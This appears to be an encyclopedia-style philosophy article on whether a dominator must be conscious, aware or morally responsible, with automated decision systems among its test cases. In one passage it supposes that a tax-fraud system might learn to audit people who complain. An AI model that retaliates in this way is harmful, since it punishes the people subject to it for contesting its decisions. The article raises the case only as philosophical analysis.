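# Whether a dominator must be conscious or morally responsible

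## Domination and the conditions its holder might have to meet

In republican political philosophy, a person is dominated when another agent has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent uses it. On this view, freedom is the absence of domination. "Republican" here refers to a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the English, American and French revolutions. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century, and much of the current debate about domination responds to Pettit's version.

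The dominator is the agent who holds the power. The standard examples are slaveholders, tyrants, husbands under laws that put wives in their charge, employers who can fire at will, and states. All of these are people or organisations of people. They pursue aims and know roughly what they can do. The individuals among them have feelings, and others can hold them responsible. Philosophers disagree about which of these properties domination requires, and the standard examples do little to settle the question because the properties nearly always occur together.

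### The slaveholder who never interferes

Republicans usually introduce their idea of freedom with a mild slaveholder. The law lets him treat the people he enslaves as he pleases, even whip them, but he happens to leave them alone. The theory of freedom that Isaiah Berlin made famous in "Two Concepts of Liberty" counts people as free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, so it counts these people as fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds two consequences that many find even harder to accept. People enslaved by a mild slaveholder would be freer than those enslaved by a cruel one, and someone who gradually learned to avoid trouble by reading the slaveholder's moods would grow freer as they did so. Republicans grant that such people are better off but deny that they are freer, because what they can do still depends on what the slaveholder wants.

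Colonies are a political version of the case. An empire may govern a colony lightly, and the government that follows independence may pass far more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made these people less free. Joseph Priestley saw the matter differently in 1769, when the American colonies were still paying modest taxes. He argued that whoever could compel the colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

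Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at his discretion. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people still walk through only with his permission. Pettit calls this standby control.

### Interference and unchecked power

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) quotes Pettit's three-part definition from 1997, on which one person has dominating power over another to the extent that they have "the capacity to interfere", "on an arbitrary basis", in "certain choices that the other is in a position to make". The capacity has to be more or less ready for use. A man who owns a gun but left it at home does not yet have power over the people in the park, though he might come to have it.

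Pettit's restatement in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) keeps this structure. A person is dominated in a choice insofar as another agent, individual or collective, has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. An agent can interfere by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates most of them with a bicycle. Crushing the bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Persuading a credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option. A neighbour who credibly threatens to slash the tyre if the bicycle leaves the drive has already interfered.

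Domination can exist without interference. Pettit's example is an employer with the power to fire staff for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer may let everyone speak as they like, but the staff still speak only with the employer's permission. Pettit considers domination a serious complaint only when the power is over what he calls the basic liberties, such as communicating, associating with others, moving house or managing one's own affairs. A stranger's ability to take the last seat in a café is far less serious.

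In Pettit's account of domination, an "arbitrary" power of interference is an unchecked one. The power need not be used randomly, since a slave who can predict the slaveholder perfectly is no less in his power. Nor must it be used unjustly. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" is a moral judgment about how the power is used. If domination were defined in the second sense, nobody could identify it without first settling what justice requires.

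On Pettit's account, a power is checked when the person subject to it controls it. He imagines Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob may frustrate her that evening, but he does so on her instructions, so his power over her is not arbitrary. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, has asked for less. On his view, rules that everyone knows and that reliably bind the powerful can be enough, whoever wrote them. Lovett himself discusses a case that shows the problem with this proposal, in which a ruling group writes down its own privileges and lets independent judges enforce them. The subordinate groups gain predictability, but it is much less clear whether they have escaped domination. Many republicans prefer a standard closer to Pettit's, on which power stays unchecked until the people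 under it control it.

Few protections are absolute, so republicans also need a way to judge how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which people have enough security when they can look others in the eye without the others' power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a defiant slave is dominated even if he feels no fear, and a very timid person is not dominated by someone who has no power over them, even if they cringe before that person. A person can even discover years later that someone had held such power over them, and Pettit thinks they would be right to conclude that they had been less free than they believed.

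### Why storms do not dominate

A storm that closes a mountain road removes an option as completely as a tyrant who closes it. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that any external obstacle makes a choice unfree if it blocks what the person wants to do. Republicans disagree, because although the traveller cannot cross, they don't need anyone's permission, don't have to placate anyone and don't have to worry that someone will change their mind.

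That does not make natural obstacles trivial. In the account that Pettit gives, disease or a blocked road reduces a person's capacity to choose, and without the capacity the question of whether the choice is free does not arise. His earlier terms for the contrast were that such factors "condition" freedom while domination "compromises" it. The two often meet, since illness or poverty can leave someone at the mercy of a carer or a lender. In that situation the republican's complaint about domination is a complaint about the carer's power, and the illness explains how the carer came to have it. (Some theorists hold that laws, norms or markets can dominate without any particular agent behind them, a view known as structural domination.)

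Much of the explanation of why only agents dominate relies on the contrast between a slaveholder and a storm, but this contrast leaves open what an agent has to be. The storm has no goals, no information about what it can do, no feelings and no understanding of moral reasons, and it is never at fault. The slaveholder differs from it in all these ways, so we need intermediate cases to find out which difference matters.

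### Five candidate conditions

At least five conditions are worth separating. A dominator might need:

1. a functional will, which is a capacity to represent the world and pursue goals across varied circumstances, defined without reference to experience (a robot that adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings has one, as Pettit uses the idea of an agent);
2. awareness of its power, which means having information about that power available for use in deciding what to do;
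3. phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the thing in question;
4. fitness to be held responsible, which is an ability to grasp and respond to moral reasons, so that praise and blame make sense;
5. blameworthiness, which means being at fault for a particular act, omission or holding of power.

Gädeke describes a visitor to the park who is carrying a gun in his bag without knowing it. He has a will like anyone else's and the physical means to threaten everyone present, but he is unaware of his power. On Pettit's view he dominates nobody, because such a person has the material resources to interfere but is, strictly speaking, unable to.

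A guard dog that has learned it can keep a visitor pinned in a corner has goals, some grasp of its power and, presumably, experiences. But it does not respond to moral reasons, and resenting it is a mistake of some kind. Being conscious is therefore not enough to make something fit to be held responsible.

Blameworthiness is a stronger condition than being a morally responsible agent. A husband may have legal powers over his wife that he never wanted, never uses and cannot give up. He is an ordinary adult who can answer for what he does, but it is hard to name anything he has done wrong. The kindly husband is a standard republican example of a dominator, which casts doubt on the idea that domination requires fault.

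Meeting one condition on the list does not necessarily mean meeting all the earlier ones. Many people hold companies morally responsible for what they do, but few think that a company, as distinct from its staff, feels anything. If both views are correct, something can be fit to be held morally responsible without being phenomenally conscious.

### Information and experience

Awareness and experience are the hardest pair on the list to keep apart, because people use "conscious" for both in everyday speech. In the standard treatment, *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher of mind Ned Block (1995) calls consciousness a mongrel concept and separates two of the concepts it combines.

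Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see red, hear a drill or be in pain. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require the control of speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

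Block's argument begins from blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when made to choose between, for example, a vertical and a horizontal line there, they guess correctly far more often than chance. Their brains have the information, but they cannot use it unprompted. Other writers had concluded that conscious experience is what normally lets people use such information. Block objected that these patients lack both the experience and access to the information, and that nobody had shown that the missing experience causes the loss of access.

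Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient to show that phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness are different concepts. This patient has learned to prompt himself, so that facts about his blind area come to him much as some people just know what time it is. He can reason and talk about what is there without any visual experience of it. Block knew of no real patient like this. He also described a robot that is computationally identical to a human being but whose silicon brain supports no experience. He thought such a robot conceivable, though he admitted that this was very controversial. His example of the reverse case was someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. He held that the person had been experiencing the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

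The claim that a slaveholder must be aware of his power can mean that information about it is available to him when he decides what to do, or that he also has some felt sense of being in charge. Pettit defends an awareness condition on the grounds that people cannot choose to use a power they do not know they have. This argument concerns information that an agent can act on, so anyone who wants to require experience as well needs a further argument, perhaps that nothing without experience really chooses, or that Block's robot is impossible.

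### Why the answer matters

Suppose an official decides whether families keep their housing benefit. The families cannot appeal, so they take care not to offend the official. The authority then gives the decisions to an automated system with the same discretion, and eventually no one can override it. The families can lose their homes as easily as before, and they have no more control over the outcome. If domination requires a conscious dominator and the system has no experiences, the families are no longer dominated. The same follows if domination requires a dominator who is fit to be held responsible and the system is not, so under either requirement a government could, in principle, end domination by automating the decisions.

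Something close to the first half of this story already happens at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses and delivery firms where algorithms have replaced human bosses. These systems assign workloads, cut paid hours and dismiss people who fall short of standards the algorithms generate. The workers typically have no way to contest the result.

A defender of the demanding conditions has two replies. The first is that people control the machine and dominate through it. This is surely right about the warehouse, where managers can change the software or turn it off, so only cases in which nobody keeps control properly test the conditions. The second reply accepts the odd result. On this view, the families are in serious trouble, but their trouble resembles living on a flood plain, and calling it domination only obscures what was distinctive about the slaveholder.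 But the families' reasons for caution may not have changed. If the system, unlike a river, responds to how claimants behave, they have as much reason to placate it as they had to placate the official.

Loosening the conditions also risks what critics of republicanism call "cheap domination". If the power to interfere is everywhere, domination becomes unavoidable and stops being worth a complaint. Critics usually give human examples, such as a strong person who could overpower a weaker neighbour but never would, but the worry applies to devices too. A park gate that locks itself at dusk detects the change in light, acts reliably towards a goal and removes an option from anyone still inside. Hardly anybody would say that the gate dominates those people, and a theory that requires only a functional will has to explain why it doesn't.

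## Whether acting on goals is enough to have a will

Republicans describe a dominated person as dependent on someone else's will, but they can mean something fairly minimal by "will". For Pettit, a functional will is enough to make something an agent, whatever it consists of, as long as its representations of its circumstances guide it to its goal reliably, though not necessarily every time. A river isn't an agent by this definition. It reaches the sea from many starting points, but if a landslide blocks the valley, the water collects behind it. A man walking to the coast is an agent, because he sees the landslide and looks for another road.

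According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's version of the requirement is that nobody can dominate or be dominated without a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. How much this adds to Pettit's version depends on what counts as a belief. If any state that represents how things stand and guides action is a belief, and any state that sets a goal is a desire, the two requirements are nearly the same. If only a creature with an inner life can have beliefs, Lovett's is much stronger. But that reading fits badly with his view that organised groups can dominate people, unless groups have experiences too. On the first reading, many animals meet the requirement, which some people will take as an objection to that reading.

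### Making plans and taking them

Pettit divides agents by how they cope with new circumstances. A plan-making agent works out what to do across a relatively open range of situations. A plan-taking agent has a ready response for each of a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one it is in. A local council that tries to reduce dangers to the public on the roads, in schools or at the beach has to make plans. The lifesavers it hires for the beach at weekends are plan-taking agents, with one drill for a swimmer caught in a rip current, another for someone with cramp in deep water, and another for someone drifting towards sharp rocks.

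In Pettit's view, the council would dominate the residents of one neighbourhood if it had the power to discriminate against them, and the team of lifesavers would dominate beachgoers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

Pettit used to have a stricter standard for what counts as a will. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) compared several ways in which people can have an effect together. Consumers move prices through their separate purchases without organising. A corporation has an "enduring will" because it forms judgments and purposes that it maintains over an open-ended range of situations. People who join a consumer boycott fall in between. They coordinate only for a narrow purpose, so they have at most an "episodic will". Pettit now sets aside the assumption that a will has to operate over open-ended circumstances, but only for the purposes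 of his current argument.

A good reason to relax the assumption is that lifesavers who can send a swimmer home on a whim have joint power over the swimmer, whether or not the same team could also run a school. But relaxing it makes simple devices harder to exclude. Suppose the park gate that locks itself at dusk also opens if it detects smoke and stays shut in high winds. It has a small set of responses and registers which one the situation calls for, so it looks rather like the lifesavers. The lifesaving team is made up of people who could improvise if no drill applied, and the gate contains no people, but Pettit's definition doesn't depend on that difference.

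A better way to exclude the gate is to ask what it controls. Pettit says that a collective dominates if it can use interference to control how someone exercises their basic liberties. The gate controls only whether it is open or shut. If a visitor climbs over the wall, the gate does nothing, because it does not track where the visitor goes. A guard with orders to keep people in would go after the visitor. So the gate may be a very simple agent, but it has no power over anyone's choices, and a republican can exclude it on that ground without requiring dominators to be conscious or responsible. The drawback is that a slightly better device, which follows visitors and closes whichever exit they head for, would count as having that power.

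### When a collection of people has a will

Most republicans want companies and states to count as dominators, and some of their critics agree that such bodies have wills. Niko Kolodny, the political philosopher whose objections Pettit is answering, thinks the state has a will because it makes decisions and acts in a coordinated and structured way. But collections of people again raise the problem of counting too much as domination. The students in any classroom could stop the lecture if they all chose to, and if that possibility were enough for domination, almost everyone would be dominated. Kolodny argues that republicans cannot avoid this result.

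They reply that people who could form a group do not yet have the power that the group would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the classroom with an expensive restaurant that a homeless man has entered, hoping to use the toilet. A student who charged the lectern would have no reason to expect the others to follow, whereas a diner who told the man to leave could count on support from the staff and the other diners. Lovett calls the people in the restaurant a latent team because they have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together, even though nobody has held a meeting.

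The diners presumably all want the man to go, so one could say that their joint will is just the sum of their individual wishes. The same could be said of companies and states. To answer this objection, republicans need a case in which a group arrives at a view that its members do not share.

### How a board can reach a decision that most of its members oppose

Suppose a company has a three-member disciplinary board. Its rules require it to dismiss a worker if the worker did what they are accused of and conduct of that kind is serious. Otherwise the rules forbid dismissal. The members judge as follows.

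| | Did the misconduct occur? | Is it serious? | Should the board dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The worker stays if the members vote only on dismissal. But if they vote on each reason and then apply the rules to the results, the worker is dismissed, even though only one member favors dismissal.

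The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argued that it can arise in any group whose members try to base their decisions on shared reasons, and he called it the discursive dilemma. One of his examples goes further than the board example. Three workers who own their company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each claim wins by two votes to one, and if the group reasons from those results, it has to accept a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

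Groups that never vote on their reasons can run into the same difficulty over time. A board may decide cases one by one, with different members voting for different reasons. Eventually its past judgments will imply an answer to a new case that a majority may oppose.

The philosopher Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can give every member equal weight, settle each claim and each denial of a claim by counting votes in the same way, and always give complete and consistent answers. The three-member board is enough to show how the theorem works. In the case above, each of the two reasons has two votes and dismissal has one.

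- If two votes are enough to accept a claim, the board accepts both reasons. To be consistent it must then accept dismissal, which has one vote, so one vote has to be enough as well. But in that case, whenever the members split two to one, the board accepts both a claim and its denial.
- If two votes are not enough, the board cannot accept either reason. To give complete answers it must accept the denial of each, which has one vote. One vote is then enough for dismissal too, so the board dismisses the worker after rejecting both grounds for doing so.

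The board contradicts itself either way, so it has to change how it decides. It could require unanimity, but then it couldn't decide many of its cases. It could also overrule the majority on one of the reasons to make its judgments consistent. Pettit argues that many groups do hold themselves to consistent reasons, and accept that this sometimes leads them to conclusions that most of their members reject.

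This affects whose power the worker is under. Most of the board's members already think the worker should stay, so the worker can't save their job by persuading them. No member can dismiss the worker alone. The power belongs to the board, and if the workers have no control over how it uses that power, the board dominates them.

The example shows only that the board's view on dismissal need not match what most members think about dismissal. The members' votes on the two reasons still completely determine the board's decision. One such decision doesn't amount to a will, since a spreadsheet could apply the rule. A better reason for treating some groups as agents is that they keep their judgments consistent over time and act on them in new cases. Pettit denies that this involves any collective consciousness.

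The result also depends on members voting honestly. The second member, who thinks the misconduct occurred but was minor, can save the worker by voting that it never occurred. The board then finds by two votes to one that there was no misconduct, and does what most of its members wanted. If members often vote this way, their own aims explain the board's behaviour, and talking about the board's judgments adds little to the explanation.

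*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* offers some evidence on this from the courts, using a test based on how much weight a court's reasoning carries as precedent. Sometimes a court states a premise that only a minority of its judges supported. If such premises carry as much weight as rationales with majority support, that suggests the court has a mind of its own. If they carry less, the court's views look like those of its members. The study found no break between the attitudes of the court and those of its members in such cases.

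If republicans lost this argument, they would give up one reason to claim that the board has a mind of its own, but little else. Even if the board is just three people bargaining through their votes, they still work together under rules that let them end someone's employment. That makes them at least a team, and on Pettit's current account a team can dominate.

### Artificial systems by the same criteria

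If a committee can have a will because of how it functions, a machine that functions in the same way ought to be able to have one too. List develops this comparison in detail in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He says an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that set goals for how things should be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. An example is someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it.

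List thinks that some organised groups also meet these conditions, and he points to how social scientists explain what groups do. Economists treat firms as rational agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. He argues that if we can't make sense of something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it is one, just as the need for electromagnetic fields in physics gives us grounds for thinking they exist. A volcano gives us no such grounds, because we can explain an eruption without attributing beliefs to the volcano.

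The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if we can usefully predict a system by treating it as an agent, then it is one by definition. List takes successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but he thinks an agent must actually have states that represent the world and set goals. A machine could in principle produce purposeful-looking behaviour without them. He thinks sophisticated AI systems qualify on either view. He also suggests that we can see group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is social rather than electronic.

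A group's attitudes depend on those of its members, so anyone who says that the group is a distinct agent has to explain why its attitudes don't reduce to theirs. List and Pettit used the discursive dilemma to do this. There is no similar result for AI systems, but List argues that none is needed, because a machine's attitudes are not made up of anyone else's. Its designers' influence on it is only causal. Parents also shape their children a great deal, and the children still become separate agents.

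Someone who accepts Pettit's account of companies will find it hard to reject List's conclusion. They could say that a company's will comes partly from the wills of the people in it, and that a machine has no people in it. But then they would need to say what those people's wills contribute, and meeting Pettit's definition would no longer be enough for having a will.

List does not claim that every device is an agent. He gives robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots as examples of systems with limited capacities, and he says that some of these weaker systems may be better seen as advanced tools. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

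1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it;
2. having goals and directing its resources towards them;
3. estimating how well different actions would serve those goals;
4. choosing and starting an action;
5. planning a series of actions and monitoring its own progress;
6. learning when results differ from what it expected;
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

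A motion-sensitive light switch always responds to a stimulus in the same way and hardly counts as an agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks how dusty the floor is has enough of these capacities to count as a modest agent. Whether it is a weak agent or an advanced tool matters little for domination, because nobody's basic liberties depend on the vacuum cleaner. The distinction would matter more if a system with equally modest abilities controlled people's access to money or housing.

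### Whether automated systems lack wills

The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram take a very different view in *Rule by Automation* (2022). They argue that republicans have strong reasons to welcome automated decisions in government. Officials need discretion to apply laws, and this discretion leaves citizens subject to the officials' wills. A police officer who can search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has this kind of power even if citizens had an equal say in the law and can contest the search afterwards. Sparks and Jayaram propose replacing such discretion with automated systems, which "have neither wills nor intentions, so they cannot dominate by Pettit's conception".

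They also see two practical advantages. An automated system would apply the same rules to everyone, and if people could see the rules, they could plan their lives around them. Nobody would need to flatter the system, because its decisions would not depend on mood or on whether people had shown it enough deference.

People might still dominate others through the software, as in the automated warehouses, and Sparks and Jayaram accept this. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and its customers have no say in the system and no way to contest the results, the bankers exercise their will through the algorithm. But Sparks and Jayaram argue that even then, general rules laid down in advance are better than an official's whim in each case. In government, they add, the system could serve as a tool of the public if elected representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its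 decisions, and its designers restricted it to factors that everyone accepts as relevant.

These replies concern the people who control the software. They don't show that the software itself lacks a will, a claim Sparks and Jayaram make without much argument. They may reject the functional account, on which some machines could have wills, or they may have in mind software that isn't an agent under any account of agency.

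Sparks and Jayaram's most detailed example fits the second interpretation. They describe a loan system that compares an applicant's details with a standard of creditworthiness and gives an answer. A system that did only this would not pursue any goal. It would keep approving the same kind of applicant even if everyone it approved defaulted. It isn't an agent on Pettit's definition, so he can agree with Sparks and Jayaram that it dominates nobody.

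Yet they intend their argument to cover much more than this, including red-light cameras, machine-learning systems that detect tax evasion, and algorithms that make decisions about bail and parole. They say that automated decisions may involve very simple rules or highly complicated calculations, and they do not limit their argument to any particular technology. But complexity alone does not make a system an agent. A bail algorithm might weigh thousands of factors in a way that nobody can follow and still only sort defendants into categories. Chai and Railton point out that people do not usually regard image-recognition systems as agents, because these systems only predict and classify.

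Suppose a tax authority gives a system the goal of reducing fraud and lets it decide whom to audit, which records to demand and which bank accounts to freeze. When taxpayers get around one check, the system detects that fraud is rising and devises another. It controls for an outcome across an open range of situations, guided by information about them, so it is a plan-making agent on Pettit's definition. It can also interfere with how people manage their affairs by freezing their accounts. To maintain that this system has no will, Sparks and Jayaram would have to show that the functional account leaves something out.

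They hint at what that might be when they say automated systems lack an agenda and have no ends of their own to serve. Perhaps a will requires goals nobody else has assigned. But Pettit's lifesavers work towards a goal the council hired them to pursue, and he still thinks they could dominate beachgoers. Chai and Railton also deny that agents must set their own goals. The passenger in a driverless car chooses the destination, but the car still has to work out how to get there.

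Another possibility is that a will requires some initiative, and that software which acts only when prompted has none. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook discusses a system that recommends videos to maximise the time people spend watching. He rates it highly for goal-directedness, which he defines much as Pettit defines agency, but lower for autonomy, because it stays dormant until a user does something. He concludes that such systems are neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents. This may be right about the recommender, but the lifesavers' drills also begin only when a swimmer gets into trouble, so waiting for a trigger doesn't rule out a will in the sense Pettit uses when he discusses domination.

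Sparks and Jayaram leave room for artificial wills in a footnote. They say that it makes no sense to blame an automated process, but add that this would be false of "highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will", a case they set aside as remote from their concerns. The footnote doesn't mention domination, but they say that automated systems cannot dominate because they have no wills, so the same exception must apply to domination. The phrase "something equivalent to a will" also suggests that they could accept a functional account, on which a machine has a will if something in it does what a will does.

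They are therefore best read as describing software that follows rules. Their conclusion is sound for such software, provided that nobody is using it to dominate others. It becomes less secure as governments give systems objectives and more freedom in how to pursue them. The claim that nobody would need to show deference also becomes less secure, because a fraud system might learn to audit people who complain.

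## Whether a dominator must be conscious

On Pettit's view, a park visitor who carries a gun without knowing it dominates nobody, because a dominator must have a will and know about its power.

The claim that a dominator must be conscious of its power is about what information the dominator has. Whether it must also have experiences is a separate question, with quite different arguments.

### Power that its holder doesn't know about

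Suppose a woman inherits an overseas estate from an uncle she never met. The estate includes a man whom the uncle enslaved but allowed to live by himself in a nearby town. The law gives her every power over this man that her uncle had, so she could sell him or order him back to the estate. But nobody has told her that he exists.

On Pettit's view she does not dominate him. The argument seems to go like this:

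1. To dominate someone in a choice, an agent must be able to interfere in it more or less at will, so that the interference depends on what the agent decides.
2. An agent can't decide whether to use means that it doesn't know it has.
3. So while the heir remains ignorant, it is not up to her whether she interferes with the man.
4. So while she remains ignorant, she doesn't dominate him.

The first step comes from the definition of domination and explains how the heir differs from a kindly slaveholder. When the slaveholder leaves people alone, they act with his permission, but the heir leaves the man alone without having permitted anything.

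The second step is less secure than it looks. One way to test whether people have a power is to ask what would happen if they wanted to use it. If the heir wanted to sell this man, she would presumably know about him and the sale would go through, so by that test she already has the power. To avoid this result, Pettit has to hold her present information fixed and ask what she can do with it. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe, for example, can't open it at will, even though they can turn the dial to any number and the door would open if they happened to pick the right ones. Since republicans define domination as a power to interfere at will, they have some reason to prefer the test that Pettit needs.

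They also have a strategic reason. Simpson (2017) argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's theory contradicts itself. Citizens need enough power to resist their government, but people with that much power could also dominate any individual among them. The classroom of students who could stop the lecture raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Lovett and Pettit answer with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live along her route could successfully attack her, but none could do so alone. Even if two neighbours both want to attack her and would gladly cooperate, Lovett and Pettit deny that the pair dominates her unless two further conditions hold. Each neighbour must know that the other is willing, and know that the other knows he is willing too. Both must also know of some way to act together, such as an obvious place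 to meet. In a reasonably healthy society, neither can easily find out whether the other is willing, because raising the subject with the wrong neighbour is risky.

Pettit's café example works in the same way. A man walks into a café full of hostile racists, and each customer knows that anyone who tells him to get out will have the others' support. They dominate him even if nobody says a word. If the customers are just as hostile and just as ready to join in, but each believes that the others would object, Pettit denies that the group dominates him. The customers have the same strength and wishes in both versions, so the result depends entirely on what they know about each other.

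He distinguishes two kinds of possibility. In the first version it is possible for the group to throw the man out, whereas in the second it is only possible that a group able to do so will form. In either version, the man has reason to worry to the extent that he is likely to suffer interference. The first version also gives him a complaint that the second does not, which is that he is under someone's power, even if the customers are very unlikely to act.

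### Whether ignorance protects anyone

Kolodny has two objections to the awareness requirement. His first is that ignorance is hardly an "external constraint", so he doubts that it will satisfy republicans. They insist that a slaveholder's good nature doesn't make anyone free, because nothing outside him holds him back. Nothing outside the heir holds her back either, so it is hard to see why her ignorance should make anyone free.

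Pettit replies only that this consideration is not relevant. He could add that we ask what constrains a power only once someone has it. A slaveholder's kindness affects how he will use a power he already has, whereas the heir's ignorance means that she does not have such a power yet. This is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that legal title and physical means are enough for power. They will see the heir's ignorance as very weak protection, and the disagreement goes back to the two ways of testing what someone can do.

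Kolodny's second objection is that such a power is likely to come to light. Pettit grants this, but takes it to mean that domination is likely to begin, which doesn't show that it has begun.

The reply is harder to accept if the enslaved man finds the deed before the heir does. He has good reason to keep out of sight and dread the next letter from the family's lawyers. His life resembles that of someone with a slaveholder, but on Pettit's view the heir still does not dominate him.

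Lovett and Pettit discuss a similar case, in which a slave has three masters, any two of whom could control him by working together. Suppose the masters don't yet know that they could cooperate, but would quickly find out if the slave defied one of them. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may well have reason to fear them, but say this is because the masters will probably gain an ability to interfere. Until they gain it, on this view, they don't dominate him as a team. Lovett and Pettit also deny that the eyeball test shows otherwise. The test is for whether a person has enough protection against someone else's power of interference, so it presupposes that power and can't establish that it exists. They compare it to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows recovery from measles only if the child had measles.

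Drawing the line here has some merit. Before the heir finds out, the man protects himself by hiding the deed, and asking her for leniency does him no good. Once she knows, he can only try to stay in her favour. Republicans set out to describe this kind of dependence on another person's will. They can also look for a dominator elsewhere. The courts would hand the man over to anyone who presented the deed, and the state that runs them knows what its laws allow. If he has no control over what they allow, the state may dominate him even before the heir finds out.

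Deliberate ignorance is more of a problem. Suppose the heir suspects what her uncle left her and decides not to open the lawyers' envelope. It would be odd if she could avoid dominating others by leaving it unopened. A republican might answer that she can open the envelope whenever she likes, so it is already partly up to her whether she interferes. But the three masters could also find out at any time what they can do, by talking to one another, and Lovett and Pettit say that those masters don't yet dominate. The requirement probably has to allow for degrees, so that power counts for more the more easily its holder can get the information.

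### How much a dominator has to know

In a 2012 book, Pettit wrote that dominators must have "the cognitive resources required for interference". *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, points out that it is hard to say what these resources include. A slaveholder may know exactly whom he controls and which behaviour he wants to stop. The distant owners of a large corporation know their workers only as numbers on a page, but Pettit wants to say that the owners dominate them. He also thinks that a corporation can dominate a town whose economy would collapse if the firm left. A board that decides to move a factory has no idea which restaurants will close as a result, or which schools will no longer fill their classrooms.

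If these are cases of domination, a dominator doesn't need to have anyone in particular in mind. It seems enough for the agent to know roughly what kind of burden it can impose and on what sort of people.

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch would relax the requirement much further. He argues that each Roman slave had many masters, because slavery depended on citizens who were prepared to capture runaways and defend the laws that kept people enslaved. Most of these citizens had no intentions towards any particular slave. *Up Close and Personal* objects that it is unclear where the list of masters would end. Gourevitch treats the modern workplace in the same way, and there the list might include an employee of a think tank who writes in defence of capitalism, or even a worker who is ready to uphold the property laws that force him to look for a wage. The paper instead holds that such people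 help to cause domination by employers but are not dominators themselves. This keeps the awareness requirement fairly strict, since a dominator has to be in a position to decide how the people under it are treated.

None of this knowledge has to involve conscious experience. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates awareness from experience, much as Block does, and argues that groups can certainly have awareness. His definition is functional. An agent is aware of a fact, roughly, if it explicitly believes it and can draw on that belief. We can sensibly ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation, or say that an organisation turned its attention to a scandal and adopted a new code of conduct in response, without supposing that either one feels anything.

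This gives a way to apply the requirement to organisations. Suppose a property company buys a smaller firm and unknowingly acquires an old contract, stored in a box in the basement, that lets it evict several families. The company has the information in the sense that it owns the paper, but its decision-makers can't use it. On Pettit's view, the company does not dominate the families yet. Then a clerk catalogues the box and tells the lettings department. The company is now aware of its power because people who can act on the contract know about it, whether or not anyone feels powerful.

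The same goes for software. An engineer might set the permissions of the tax authority's fraud system too broadly, allowing it to freeze pensions as well as bank accounts. If the system never represents freezing pensions as an option, it is in the same position as the heir. Once it compares that action with others and can predict the results, it has about as much information as the corporation's distant owners. If it routinely tests which actions are open to it, the power is likely to be discovered soon, as Kolodny says of such powers in general.

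So the argument for awareness supports only a requirement that the dominator have usable information. Anyone who also wants to require conscious experience must show either that nothing really decides without it or that domination involves more than an agent's decisions.

### Whether real intentions need experience

John Searle gave an influential argument for the first of these claims. According to his "connection principle", people can have unconscious beliefs and desires, but only ones that could in principle become conscious. He began from the fact that we always think of things in a particular way. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same thing. Searle argued that neither facts about behaviour nor purely biological facts about nerve cells can determine which of the two a person wants. He concluded that only consciousness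 can determine this, so a state that could never become conscious isn't a belief or a desire.

Defenders of "phenomenal intentionality" reach a similar conclusion. They hold that our thoughts are ultimately about things because of what our experiences are like. On either view, a machine that could never have an experience has no intentions of its own. It may act as though it wants to evict a tenant, but only the way a thermostat acts as though it wants the room to be warm.

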